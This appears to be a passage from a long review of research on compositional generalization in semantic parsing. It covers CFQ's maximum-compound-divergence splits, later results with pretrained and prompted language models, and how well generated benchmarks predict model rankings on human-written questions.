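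With more examples, the same small model went from 2% to 56% correct at a divergence of 0.6, which weakens the idea that such networks can't handle new combinations. But the results don't show that it learned the rules. Even with a million questions and a divergence of only 0.2, it made about eight times as many errors as on a random split. About 440 rules describe the entire data set, and a model that had learned them would not need a million examples. At the higher divergences, the error was still falling at the largest size, so the experiment doesn't show where it would have stopped falling.

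Tsarkov and colleagues also enlarged the grammar in two ways and tested each version on random splits. Adding mostly vocabulary, such as words for religions and film genres, made the range of possible questions about 26 times as large. Adding 15 rules for sentence structure made it only 1.28 times as large but raised the error more. They concluded that Transformers have more trouble with new arrangements of rules than with a new word in a familiar arrangement.

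### Does a low score mean a model cannot combine parts?

An MCD score below 20% shows that a model did badly on a particular test after a particular training run. To conclude that it cannot combine known parts, one has to rule out other reasons for the failure.

Length is an obvious candidate, because training queries in the MCD splits are shorter than the test queries. Networks often have trouble producing outputs longer than any they trained on, partly because they have to produce a marker that ends the output and may learn to do so at the positions where the training outputs ended. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, traced most of this problem in Transformers to absolute positions, which number each word from the start of the sequence. They switched to relative positions, which record how far apart two words are.

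The change raised a Universal Transformer's accuracy from 21% to 100% on a SCAN split that trained on outputs of up to 26 actions and tested on longer ones. With the original cut-off of 22, the same network reached 20%. The shorter limit also removes some combinations from the training data, and examples containing them make up 80% of the test set. The original length test therefore measured generalization to new combinations as well as to longer outputs.

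On CFQ's query-length split, Csordás and colleagues raised the Universal Transformer's score from about 66% in the original experiments to 77% with absolute positions and 81% with relative ones. They could not explain the gain with absolute positions. On the MCD splits, the same changes left the average score almost unchanged at about 20%. Since changes that helped with long outputs did not help with new combinations, the end-marker problem is not the main cause of the low MCD scores.

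On the individual splits, too, a wider gap in query length did not mean lower accuracy. The standard Transformer scored 40% on MCD 1, which has the widest gap, and about 10% on the other two. Length may still affect accuracy in other ways, since a longer query has more conditions to get wrong.

Exact match could also understate a model's accuracy, because it rejects correct queries whose conditions are reordered or repeated. Keysers and colleagues found that these cases made up only 0.6% to 1.8% of the MCD 1 test set, depending on the network, so accepting them would hardly change the result.

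Exact match also gives no credit for a partly correct query. If a query has seven conditions and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 21% of its queries will be correct. In the "edit and direct M0 and M1" example, the model produced four of five conditions and scored zero. All-or-nothing scoring is sensible when one missing condition can change the answer, but a score of 20% does not mean that the model gets only a fifth of the conditions right.

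The way researchers train and select a model can matter more than these scoring details. Csordás and colleagues studied COGS, another generated test, where a model translates sentences into logical formulas. In the original experiments, training ended when performance on ordinary held-out data stopped improving, and the model scored 35% on the generalization test. Training for longer raised this to 65%, and further changes to the set-up raised it to 81%. The ordinary held-out data could not have revealed the difference, because nearly every model scores close to 100% on it.

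Csordás and colleagues concluded that researchers need validation data that also contains new combinations. Keysers and colleagues had recommended against this for CFQ. They argued that tuning a model on data that resembles the test reveals which combinations are coming, so the score reflects how well a design can adapt to one kind of novelty. Both concerns are legitimate, and a reported score is hard to interpret without knowing which practice the researchers followed. On the MCD splits, Csordás and colleagues kept the original settings and 35,000 training steps, so they did not test whether longer training would help.

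### Compound divergence is not a general scale of difficulty

Because compound divergence was strongly related to accuracy, Keysers and colleagues wrote that it seems to capture the core difficulty of compositional generalisation for these networks. But their own splits show that accuracy also depends on more than compound divergence. The standard Transformer scored 40% on MCD 1 and 11% on MCD 3, although the two splits have nearly the same divergence, 0.694 and 0.704. Tsarkov and colleagues also found that, at the same divergence and training size, accuracy tends to be lower when the program chooses its questions from a larger pool.

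A single number for a whole split also cannot show which questions will be hard. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, found that different models tend to fail on the same test items. They proposed that an item is hard if it contains a local structure (a small piece of its overall structure) that never occurred in training. This rule predicted success and failure well on five semantic parsing data sets, and much better than the alternatives they tried. It fits the error in "edit and direct M0 and M1", where each kind of joining occurred in training but the two never occurred together.

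A more direct challenge comes from *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026), which kept the test the same and varied the training data. In one of its COGS experiments, phrases like "a cat on a mat" appeared in training only as objects, and the test used them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." A Transformer trained on the basic set got 1.7% right. Adding other kinds of noun phrase in both positions, including ones with adjectives, relative clauses and plurals, raised accuracy to about 70%, and adding two invented constructions raised it to 92.4%, although the test construction still never appeared as a subject in training. Making the basic set 60% larger with more sentences of the same kinds had no effect, so the gains came from the added variety.

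They repeated the experiment on 120 versions of SCAN's training data, all but one about the same size, and trained 14 models on each. Accuracy on an unfamiliar verb or sentence structure again rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as they added more verbs or structures of the same type. When verbs and structures were similarly varied, new structures were no harder than new words. This suggests that the trouble Tsarkov and colleagues saw with structural rules may partly be due to how few examples of each type the grammar contains, although nobody has tested that on CFQ.

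In these SCAN experiments, accuracy rose with compound divergence (the correlation was 0.94 for new verbs and 0.96 for new verb phrases), the reverse of the pattern on CFQ. This happens because adding new verbs to a training set of fixed size reduces the share of its combinations that also occur in the test, which raises the divergence. The extra verbs also give the model more evidence that one verb can replace another. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is "too vague" to serve as a general measure of how well a split tests for compositionality.

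Their result does not overturn the CFQ experiments. Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence at or below 0.02, whereas in the SCAN variants it rose with compound divergence. On CFQ, they also varied compound divergence by moving questions between training and test, without adding new kinds of rule. Under these controls, higher compound divergence did make the test harder within one data set. But tests on CFQ and on another data set may differ in difficulty even if both have a compound divergence of 0.7. A low score may also mean that the training data had too little variety for the model to learn that two things are interchangeable.

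Researchers disagree about how much variety a test should provide. Moisio and colleagues discuss a strict standard from Geiger and colleagues (2019), under which a fair training set shows each operation with every kind of input it is given in the test. By that standard, many tests of new sentence structures are unfair. Moisio and colleagues reject it as a requirement because people easily understand sentences whose structure is new to them. Even if a test is fair in their sense, a failure does not show whether the fault lies in the model's design or in what it had a chance to learn.

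*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses another measure, which compares the positions and pairs in which building blocks appear in the training and test data. The difference between the two sets also tracks model performance. Several statistics can therefore predict accuracy on the data sets where researchers developed them, so a good correlation on one such data set is weak evidence that a statistic measures the underlying difficulty.

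The method can work without a question generator, as long as researchers can identify the parts of each example. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues, 2024) applied the same two formulas to videos of people working in their kitchens. The atoms were 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes from descriptions of the videos. The chosen split had an atom divergence below 0.02 and a compound divergence above 0.6, so a model might see people cutting onions and washing celery in training, then be tested on cutting celery.

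They also tested models pretrained on large collections of text, images or video, and warned that such models are harder to interpret. Both divergences account only for the training set the researchers built. If "cut the celery" appeared in a model's pretraining data, the combination is not new to that model, whatever the formula gives for the split.

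## Results with pretrained language models

The first networks tested on CFQ were trained only on its training questions, and the best of them averaged 18.9% on the three MCD splits. Within three years, researchers raised the best score to 95.0% with a model pretrained on a great deal of other text and code. This pretraining makes the new scores hard to compare with the old ones.

### From 19% to 91%

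Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested T5, a family of Transformers pretrained on English web text to fill in missing words. They fine-tuned each model (continued its training) on CFQ. The smallest T5 averaged 28.0% on the MCD splits, against 21.4% when trained on CFQ without pretraining. Scores rose slowly with model size. The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), about 180 times as many as the smallest, and reached 40.9%.

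Pretraining helped far more on SCAN's "jump" test, where it raised the smallest model's score from 1.4% to 84.1%. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives similar words similar representations, so the model can treat "jump" like "walk". Swapping one word for another solves the "jump" test but very little of an MCD split, where the new combinations often involve larger pieces of a sentence. No version of T5 scored above 15.4% on SCAN's own MCD splits. CGPS, a network designed for SCAN, scored 98.8% on "jump" but 7.1% on CFQ's MCD splits, below the ordinary networks from the original experiments.

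Part of the difficulty comes from SPARQL itself. The question "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" needs four lines in SPARQL, one for each pairing of a director with a film. Furrer and colleagues let the model write one line that grouped the two directors and the two films, which a program then expanded. The average rose only to 42.1%, with a margin of error of 9 points, so the gain may be due to chance. In 2021, Herzig and colleagues rewrote the queries in a different way and raised the score of a T5 with 3 billion parameters from 49.5% to 83.9%. The model and the questions stayed the same, so much of the apparent difficulty with new combinations came from the output format.

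| Approach | Year | Average on CFQ's MCD splits |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer, no pretraining | 2019 | 18.9% |
| Largest T5 | 2020 | 40.9% |
| Largest T5, grouped queries | 2020 | 42.1% |
| HPD, a specialised model | 2020 | 67.3% or 69.0% |
| T5 with 3 billion parameters, rewritten queries | 2021 | 83.9% |
| LeAR, a specialised model | 2021 | 90.9% |
| Codex with dynamic least-to-most prompting | 2022 | 95.0% |

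The figures come from different teams and are not exact. HPD, which predicts a query's conditions as a partly ordered set instead of a string, has two averages because later papers report different figures for it. For the 3-billion-parameter T5, Furrer and colleagues reported 40.2% and Herzig and colleagues 49.5%, both without rewritten queries. A difference of a few points between two rows therefore means little.

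*Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2021) introduces LeAR. One part of the model learns to arrange the words of a question into a tree, and the other assigns a meaning to each short phrase and an operation to each point where phrases join. For CFQ, Liu and colleagues defined two operations by hand. One means "and", as in "Italian female", and the other links a relation to its object, as in "marries an Italian". The model can use the rest of the sentence to interpret a single word, because "editor" is a relation in "an editor of M1" and a type of person in "an Italian editor". When it joins phrases, it uses only the phrases themselves, so a phrase has to mean the same thing wherever it occurs.

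LeAR shows that CFQ's training questions contain enough information to solve most of the test, provided that a model starts with the right assumptions. Those assumptions suit CFQ particularly well because a program built its questions from a grammar, much as the model assumes. Liu and colleagues also trained the model on short questions before moving on to longer ones. Without this step, the average fell to 71.9% and results varied widely between runs.

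### Breaking a question into smaller ones

In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 models tuned on code. They put worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives, rather than updating its parameters by training on CFQ. Their method extends least-to-most prompting, in which a model solves a series of easier problems that lead up to the hard one. Least-to-most prompting had already reached 99.7% accuracy on SCAN with only 14 examples.

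CFQ is harder for this method because it has more than 50 Freebase types and relations, too many to show in one short prompt. Its phrases also can't be translated separately, because a phrase such as "a art director" (CFQ does not adjust "a" to "an") becomes a relation to a particular film in one question and a type of person in another. Drozdov and colleagues therefore choose new examples for each question and make every intermediate step a complete question. They illustrate this with a question that asks for a film editor who was influenced by two people, "a cinematographer that wrote M3, M4, and M5" and "M1's editor".

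First, the model breaks the sentence into pieces. Given one prompt, it marks the noun phrases, which a program replaces with placeholders, leaving "Which N1 was influenced by N2 that wrote N3 and influenced by N4". Given a second prompt, the model finds the clause "N2 that wrote N3", which becomes N5. With further prompts, it marks the verb phrases, labels the parts of speech and reduces verbs to their basic forms. A few lines of Python then assemble the pieces into a tree.

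The second stage picks examples from a pool of 1,000 questions, drawn at random from the 95,743 in the training set. A program looks for examples whose trees have a similar shape to the question's, such as one about a film director influenced by M1 and by someone who founded two companies. It also looks for examples that contain the question's individual words, preferably in a similar position. For "editor", it finds a question about an actor who influenced "M1's editor". The program picks 24 examples for this question, which are added to 12 fixed ones that explain how to translate very simple questions.

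Finally, the model answers a sequence of questions, and each answer stays in the prompt for the next:

| Question | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Which film editor was influenced by a cinematographer | Writes out the meaning of each phrase, then a query |
| The same, "that wrote M3" | Adds a line for M3 |
| The same, with M5 | Adds a line for M5 |
| The same, with M4 | Adds a line for M4 |
| Which film editor was influenced by M1's editor | Writes a separate short query |
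| The full question | Joins the two queries |

The last answer is a query with eight conditions. It searches for a film editor, `?x0`, who was influenced by two people, `?x1` and `?x2`. `?x1` must have edited M1. `?x2` must be a cinematographer who wrote M3, M4 and M5, with a separate line for each of the three.

In the last step, the model had to do more than copy. Both earlier queries used `?x1` for the person who did the influencing, so it had to rename one of the variables to avoid a clash.

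This method scored 94.3%, 95.3% and 95.5% on the three splits. To see how much the decomposition contributed, Drozdov and colleagues compared it with simpler prompts on 500 questions from MCD 1. Prompting with ordinary examples, chosen because they shared words with the question, scored 80.8%. Chain-of-thought prompting, which also asks the model to write out intermediate steps, scored 87.2%, and the full method scored 94.4%. The two simpler methods used a vote among 16 attempts, and without it they scored 69.8% and 75.4%. Even prompting this model with ordinary examples thus did about as well as HPD.

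People still supplied a good deal of knowledge. The 1,000 examples don't include the fixed examples or the dozens of sample questions that show the model how to break a sentence into phrases. Drozdov and colleagues also refined the method by studying errors on 100 validation questions from MCD 1, where successive additions raised accuracy from 55% to 99%. Scores on MCD 2 and MCD 3 were just as high, so fitting the prompts to one split doesn't explain the result. The experiment shows that a pretrained model can reliably combine the parts of a CFQ question when people have designed the procedure for taking it apart.

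### How the 2022 study changed the task

Drozdov and colleagues adapted CFQ for a model that learns only from its prompt. They spent about an hour replacing the 52 long Freebase names with readable ones by hand, so that `ns:film.film_art_director.films_art_directed` became `art_directed`. They also removed the lines that require two people to be different. These lines always accompany the sibling and spouse relations, so a program could put them back.

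Before checking for an exact match, a program also standardized both the model's query and the stored one. It sorted the lines, renumbered the variables, and used a single direction for relations with two forms, such as "directed" and "directed by". It also removed malformed lines and any type statements that another line already implied. For example, a query that says someone played a role in M0 need not also say that this person is an actor.

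Most of these changes don't affect a query's meaning, and the stricter original scoring would have marked some correct queries wrong. Type errors accounted for 24 of the 45 failures at the first stage of the development tests. In one, the model added a line classifying M2's Dutch spouse as a person, which the stored query omits. In another, it omitted the same kind of line for a question beginning with "Who", where the stored query includes it. A reader could not work out these CFQ conventions from the English.

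To check whether the changes made the task easier, Drozdov and colleagues reran a fine-tuned T5 on the altered version, and its scores stayed within one or two points of the published ones. This suggests that the comparison with the older T5 results is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the comparison with LeAR is. A fine-tuned model can learn CFQ's names and conventions from almost 96,000 examples, so simplifying them helps it much less than it helps a model that sees a few dozen. The lead of about four points over LeAR could therefore partly reflect the altered task, although the rise from 18.9% is far too large to be explained that way. Exact match also depends on the stored queries, so any errors in them can lower a correct model's score.

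### When the training set is not all a model has seen

The text used to pretrain a model may already include the combinations that a split holds back. One example is COGS, the generated test whose answers are logical formulas. Its training set uses "hedgehog" in a single sentence, as part of the subject, and its test set uses the word as an object, as in "Emma liked the hedgehog." T5 learned from a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of web text, which almost certainly included the word in both positions.

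Researchers have measured the effect by replacing these words with invented ones such as "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not occur in T5's pretraining text. Accuracy on the generalization test fell from about 83% to between 64% and 69%. When they instead gave each word a new entry in the model's vocabulary, accuracy fell to between 6% and 32%.

The first of these drops came mainly from the unfamiliar words rather than their new positions. T5 scored 70% to 78% on the invented words when they appeared in the same position as in training, and 74% to 80% when they appeared in new positions. With new vocabulary entries, the position did matter. The best version scored 79% in the familiar position and 37% in the new one. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and confirmed that the accuracy of pretrained models drops sharply after such replacements,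 while that of models without pretraining does not.

The benefit of pretraining goes beyond exposure to the same words, and some of it seems to be a general skill with structured text. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on programming languages, also did much better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly hurt performance.

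These results probably apply only partly to CFQ. CFQ's splits do not depend on keeping a particular word out of certain positions, and placeholders such as M0 replace the names. But ordinary English has many phrases like "edited and directed", and the training data of a model trained on code contains many database queries. That data is unlikely to contain CFQ-style questions paired with their queries outside CFQ itself.

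A short literature search in December 2026 found no direct evidence that any model's pretraining data included CFQ itself, which would be the most direct form of exposure. When Drozdov and colleagues asked Codex to translate CFQ questions into SPARQL without examples, its output looked like SPARQL but scored 0%, which they took as a sign that it had not memorised CFQ. This is fairly weak evidence, since nothing in such an instruction calls for CFQ's particular format. They also point out that plain prompting did worse than their method and that the intermediate questions were new. Both facts make wholesale memorisation unlikely, but neither shows that the combinations were new to the model.

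Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, avoid the problem by not splitting the data. They show a model every example and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. In their task, each of four letters determines four cells of a 4 × 4 grid, and each letter has two possible values, so there are 16 examples. A program that uses the rules needs a table with eight entries, each linking one letter to four cells. Each letter or cell counts as one unit, so this program has size 8 × 5 = 40, while one that lists the 16 examples has size 16 × 20 = 320. Each wrong output adds 20, and the total is converted to a score from 0, for a program no better than a list of the examples, to 100, for one that captures all the rules.

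When each letter controlled one row of the grid, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93. When the cells were scattered at random, the same models scored 1 and 10. Their programs still got almost every output right, but mostly by copying in the examples, so a test of outputs alone would have given them nearly full marks. GPT-4o had the opposite problem on the rows, where its program was short but got almost all of the outputs wrong. These scores can't replace CFQ's, because the task measures how well a model discovers rules, whereas CFQ's test also requires applying them to new questions.

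### Can a model that answers the parts answer the whole?

*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) tests pretrained models on families of related questions, using data from DBpedia. In one family, the first question asks for the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama. The second asks for the spouse of a child of Marian Shields Robinson, Michelle Obama's mother. Together they contain everything needed for a third, which asks who is both the spouse of Robinson's child and the parent of Malia Obama.

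To build each family, a program finds a pattern of linked facts in DBpedia, with two or three chains that meet at the answer. Each chain has two or three facts, so the largest pattern has nine. The program then writes a question and a query for the whole pattern and for every connected part of it, using 1,070 hand-made dictionary entries for the wording. The easy, medium and hard versions of the data set each have 2,803 questions.

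Training questions contain up to 75% of the facts in the full pattern in the easy version, 50% in the medium version and 25% in the hard version, but always at least two facts where needed to show how facts combine. The remaining questions are sorted by size, and the larger half forms the test set. Unlike most experiments on CFQ, CompoST runs each query and compares the answers. Its F1 score combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are returned, and a perfect score is 1.

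Schmidt and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Phi-4 (14 billion), Qwen2.5-Coder and OLMo 2 (7 billion each), and GPT-4o-mini. They ran more than 400 experiments, and the table gives the test score of the best set-up of each kind:

| Set-up | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
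| Relevant parts in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Relevant parts in the prompt, fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The first two rows are poor evidence about combining parts, because the models often failed on the parts themselves. *Towards Reliable Compositional Behavior in QALD Systems*, a companion paper by the same three researchers, breaks down the best instructions-only result on the hard version by number of facts. The score was 0.34 on questions about a single fact and 0.03 on questions about nine. Even with examples in the prompt, the single-fact score was only 0.51. The models also had to produce DBpedia's names for people and relations, a step that CFQ's placeholders and the 2022 study's readable names mostly remove.

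Fine-tuning gives a fairer test. On the hard version, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.95 on its training questions, so it had learned the parts, but only 0.01 on questions with nine facts. Errors add up in longer queries, as they do under exact match on CFQ, but a model that got each fact right 90% of the time would still get about 39% of nine-fact questions completely right.

In the last two rows, the models don't need to remember anything about DBpedia, because the prompt includes up to ten solved questions that together cover every part of the new one. Scores improved but never rose above 0.57. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the results do not justify assuming that language models work compositionally.

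However, their test always combines new arrangements with greater size, so it has the same weakness as the length splits of CFQ. A model might combine two or three familiar parts correctly and still fail on nine. One family of questions in the medium version fits this pattern. The fine-tuned model did relatively well on questions with up to two more facts than those in training, but got almost all larger ones wrong.

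Dynamic least-to-most prompting handles size by adding one part at a time. None of the CompoST experiments used it, so its 95.0% on CFQ is compatible with the low scores on CompoST. Taking sentences apart, the step that people designed for Codex, may be the hardest for models. *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (2025) tested larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on turning language into formal code. When the task required only putting parts together, four of the five models made errors less than 10% of the time. One of the four, Mistral Large, was weak at taking sentences apart.

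All the models in CompoST date from 2024, and most are small. The two open models that Schmidt and colleagues fine-tuned had 7 billion parameters each because their hardware could not handle larger ones in reasonable time. The results are good evidence about models of that kind, but little evidence about the much stronger ones available at the end of 2026.

### No current score on CFQ

The same literature search found no published score on CFQ's MCD splits, or on a close successor, for any model released in 2025 or 2026. The 95.0% score shows what Codex could do in 2022 with carefully designed prompts. Later research uses CFQ for other purposes. For example, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) trains Transformers on MCD 2, which it calls the most challenging split, to study how their internal representations change during training.

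Recent work on COGS suggests that an average score would not be enough anyway. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (*Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*) compare a COGS task on which models generally succeed with one on which, they report, no current model makes any progress. But in 2022, Drozdov and colleagues scored 99.2% on the whole COGS generalization test after simplifying its output format and having the model break up each sentence first. If that test included the hard task, whether a model can solve it depends heavily on how much of the work people do beforehand.

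## Comparisons with questions written by people

Almost every score so far comes from program-generated questions. People word the same request in many ways, so a model could do well on CFQ and badly on human-written questions, or the reverse. Existing experiments suggest that generated tests poorly predict how models rank on human-written ones, although none of the main comparisons includes CFQ.

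### Splitting human-written questions by their queries

CFQ's splits depend on a record of the rules used to generate each question, and questions written by people have no such record. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) instead defined atoms and compounds using only the queries, which follow a formal grammar however people phrase the questions. In a query for the longest river, for example, `longest` and `river` are atoms, and `longest(river)` is a compound. They call a split made this way a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split, because the query is the target that the model has to produce.

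Their program first divides the questions at random, then swaps questions until every atom in the test set also occurs in training. It then keeps swapping pairs of questions as long as a swap raises compound divergence. This controls the atoms less tightly than CFQ's splits do, because an atom can appear only once in training and still be common in the test set.

GeoQuery has 880 human-written questions about US geography, and Spider pairs human-written questions with SQL queries. GeoQuery's TMCD split has a compound divergence of only 0.19, compared with about 0.7 for CFQ's. Even so, the accuracy of a T5 model with 220 million parameters fell from 92.9% on the standard split to 54.3% on the TMCD split. Rare atoms explain part of the drop, since in 53% of the model's wrong answers, the correct query contains an atom that appears in only one training example. In 26% of the wrong answers, the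 model's first error came where the correct symbol had never followed the previous two in training. A TMCD score therefore reflects difficulty with both new combinations and parts rarely seen in training.

The table compares five approaches, with all figures in per cent. Syntactic Attention is a network that handles sentence structure and word meaning separately, and CGPS is the network designed for SCAN that did badly on CFQ. Shaw and colleagues developed NQG and the hybrid.

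| Approach | SCAN, length | SCAN, MCD | GeoQuery, standard | GeoQuery, length | GeoQuery, TMCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic Attention | 15.2 | 2.9 | 77.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 |
| CGPS | 20.3 | 2.0 | 62.1 | 9.3 | 32.3 |
| T5 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 92.9 | 39.1 | 54.3 |
| NQG | 100 | 100 | 76.8 | 37.4 | 41.1 |
| NQG with T5 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 52.2 | 56.6 |

CGPS beat T5 on SCAN's length split, but on GeoQuery's length split it scored less than a quarter of what T5 did. Shaw and colleagues concluded that how approaches rank on SCAN does little to predict how they rank on GeoQuery.

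### A learned grammar with a language model behind it

NQG learns a grammar from the training data. It starts with one rule for every training example, which reproduces the training set perfectly and covers nothing else. It then searches for more general rules that make some of the existing ones unnecessary. On SCAN, one such rule turns "X thrice" into X X X, whatever X is. A new rule stays only if it shortens the total description of the data:

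```
L = l_N × C_N + l_T × C_T − Σ log2( Z(x, y) / Z(x) )
```

The first two terms give the size of the grammar. C_N is the number of placeholders in the rules, such as X, C_T is the number of words and symbols, and l_N and l_T are the number of bits allotted to each placeholder and to each word or symbol. The last term is a sum over all training pairs of a question x and its output y. Z(x, y) is the number of ways the rules can produce that pair, and Z(x) is the number of ways they can produce x with any output. If every way of producing a question leads to the correct output, the ratio Z(x, y)/Z(x) is 1 and the question adds nothing to the total. If only one way in four does, the question adds two bits.

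Once the grammar is complete, a neural network chooses the most likely way to apply it to each new question. If the rules don't cover a question, NQG gives no answer, and the hybrid uses T5's answer instead.

The hybrid of a grammar and T5 solved every split of SCAN. On GeoQuery, it scored 13 points higher than T5 alone on the length split and about two points higher on the TMCD split, where the grammar covered only 43.7% of the test questions but got 94.1% of those right. On Spider's TMCD split, the grammar covered 0.6% of the questions, and the hybrid scored 60.8%, against 60.9% for T5 alone.

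Spider differs from SCAN in two ways. Its questions are written by people, who phrase things in ways the rules don't anticipate, so a rule for "towns" doesn't help with "municipalities". Its queries are in SQL, which spreads one idea over several distant clauses, so parts of a question seldom match parts of the query. Shaw and colleagues attribute most of the failure on Spider to SQL. Human wording still mattered on GeoQuery, where the queries are much simpler in form but the grammar covered only 80% of even the standard test set.

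### Rankings across data sets

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* measures agreement between tests more broadly. It covers two generated data sets, SCAN and COGS, and two human-written ones, GeoQuery and Spider. Eight ways of dividing them gave 18 splits. The six modelling approaches were the pretrained models T5 and BART, a Transformer and two LSTMs trained from scratch, and a specialised parser called Neural-BTG.

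For each pair of splits, the study compared the rankings of the approaches using a correlation called Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of approaches that rank in the same order on both splits, minus the share that rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Splits compared | Average τ | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 | 61% |
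| Both human-written | 0.54 | 77% |
| Both generated | 0.22 | 61% |
| One generated, one human-written | 0.19 | 60% |
| The same split, trained again | 0.76 | 88% |

Chance alone would put 50% of the pairs in the same order, so the order on a generated test was only a little better than chance at predicting the order on a human-written one. It was no better at predicting the order on another generated test. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the study's threshold for high agreement.

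BART scored 0.4% on the "jump" test of SCAN, whose commands are generated, while T5 scored 95.0%. But on GeoQuery, whose questions were written by people, BART was second only to T5 on the template, TMCD and length splits.

Using the same kind of split on different data did little to raise the correlation, which averaged 0.32, compared with 0.38 for different kinds of split on the same data. The average for length splits alone was 0.16, and SCAN's length split had almost no correlation with the other three.

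Six approaches give only 15 pairs to compare, so reversing the order of one pair changes τ by 0.13. Near-zero scores on SCAN could also make its rankings arbitrary, but the study found no relation between how hard two splits were and how well their rankings agreed. The higher agreement among human-written sets may have little to do with combining parts. T5 came first on all eight of their splits, and half of the ten pairs of splits with the closest rankings included an ordinary split with no special test of new combinations.

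Generated question sets can rank models much as human-written ones do. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained 20 approaches on each of 32 reading tests, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. The approaches' scores on six human-written sets had pairwise correlations between 0.69 and 0.94. The researchers then built a set from Wikidata with no natural sentences. Its passages are strings of facts such as "Mae Jemison profession astronaut", and its questions are facts with a blank. Its ranking of the approaches was similar to that of SQuAD, a well-known set of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages.

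The generated set agreed with human-written ones because its wording varied. The program chose at random among Wikidata's alternative names, so a passage might have "birthplace" where the question had "born in". It also sometimes replaced a name with a category, such as NASA with "space agency". When Liu and colleagues removed the alternative names, nearly all the approaches scored close to 100%, so the scores no longer showed which were better. Another generated set, bAbI, also separated approaches poorly, because most scored either almost perfectly or close to chance. Liu and colleagues concluded that a generated set agrees with human-written ones only if it requires skills that the human-written ones also require.

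CFQ contains about 1.05 questions for each distinct query, so a model seldom meets two ways of asking the same thing. This makes results on CFQ less likely to agree with results on human-written questions, though nobody has measured whether they do.

### Does progress on a generated test carry over?

Someone who improves a model on a generated test wants to know whether the improvement helps elsewhere. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, modified a Transformer so that it could favour nearby words and control how much each layer's attention contributed. Its score on SCAN's "jump" test rose from 3.4% to 43.0%.

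The same change made almost no difference on a standard German-to-English translation task, where BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, went from 34.64 to 34.66. Another modification raised the "jump" score to 25.7% but lowered BLEU to 33.44, so tuning a model to SCAN can make it worse at translation.

The first change did help when training data was scarce. In translation between English and either Nepali or Sinhala, BLEU had a relative increase of 3.6% to 13.1%, but scores remained very low, with English to Nepali rising from 4.43 to 5.01.

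The modification also helped on a test of new word combinations drawn from European Parliament proceedings. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. In training, "response" appeared with only one adjective, "specific", which follows the noun in French. The model then had to translate "new response", where the adjective comes first. Across eight such nouns, the modified model produced both the right noun and the right adjective 14% more often than the original. SCAN's version of compositional generalisation therefore seems useful mainly where a model has little data or meets unfamiliar combinations, though eight nouns are a narrow basis for that claim.

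### One question in two wordings

Different data sets vary in subject, size and output format as well as wording. A cleaner comparison keeps the query fixed and changes only the English. LC-QuAD 2.0 allows this because it stores both a template version and a human rewording of each question. Diallo and Zouaq (2025), in *FRASE*, fine-tuned five language models on the template versions and tested them on both. They ran the resulting queries and compared the answers with those from the stored queries. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

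| Model | Template questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 37 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 30 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion) | 30 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 23 | 13 |
| Mistral GritLM (7 billion) | 20 | 15 |

Four of the five models lost more than 40% of their accuracy when people reworded the template questions. Phi-4 came first on both versions, but GritLM moved from last place to second. The three models that tied on the reworded questions had differed by up to seven points on the template ones, so a lead on the template questions could disappear after rewording.

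New templates hurt accuracy less than new wording did. On a split whose test templates never appeared in training, Phi-4 scored 41%, slightly more than on the ordinary split. Diallo and Zouaq suggest that the model made fewer errors there because it wrote shorter queries. The two splits have different test questions, so the comparison is only rough.

Training on human wording recovered part of the lost accuracy. Phi-4 scored 14% on the reworded questions after training on templates, 20% after training on rewordings and 30% after training on both. The table gives 21% for what appears to be the same set-up as the 14%, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. Some of the loss may also come from rewordings that no longer match their queries, which the experiment doesn't separate from real failures to understand.

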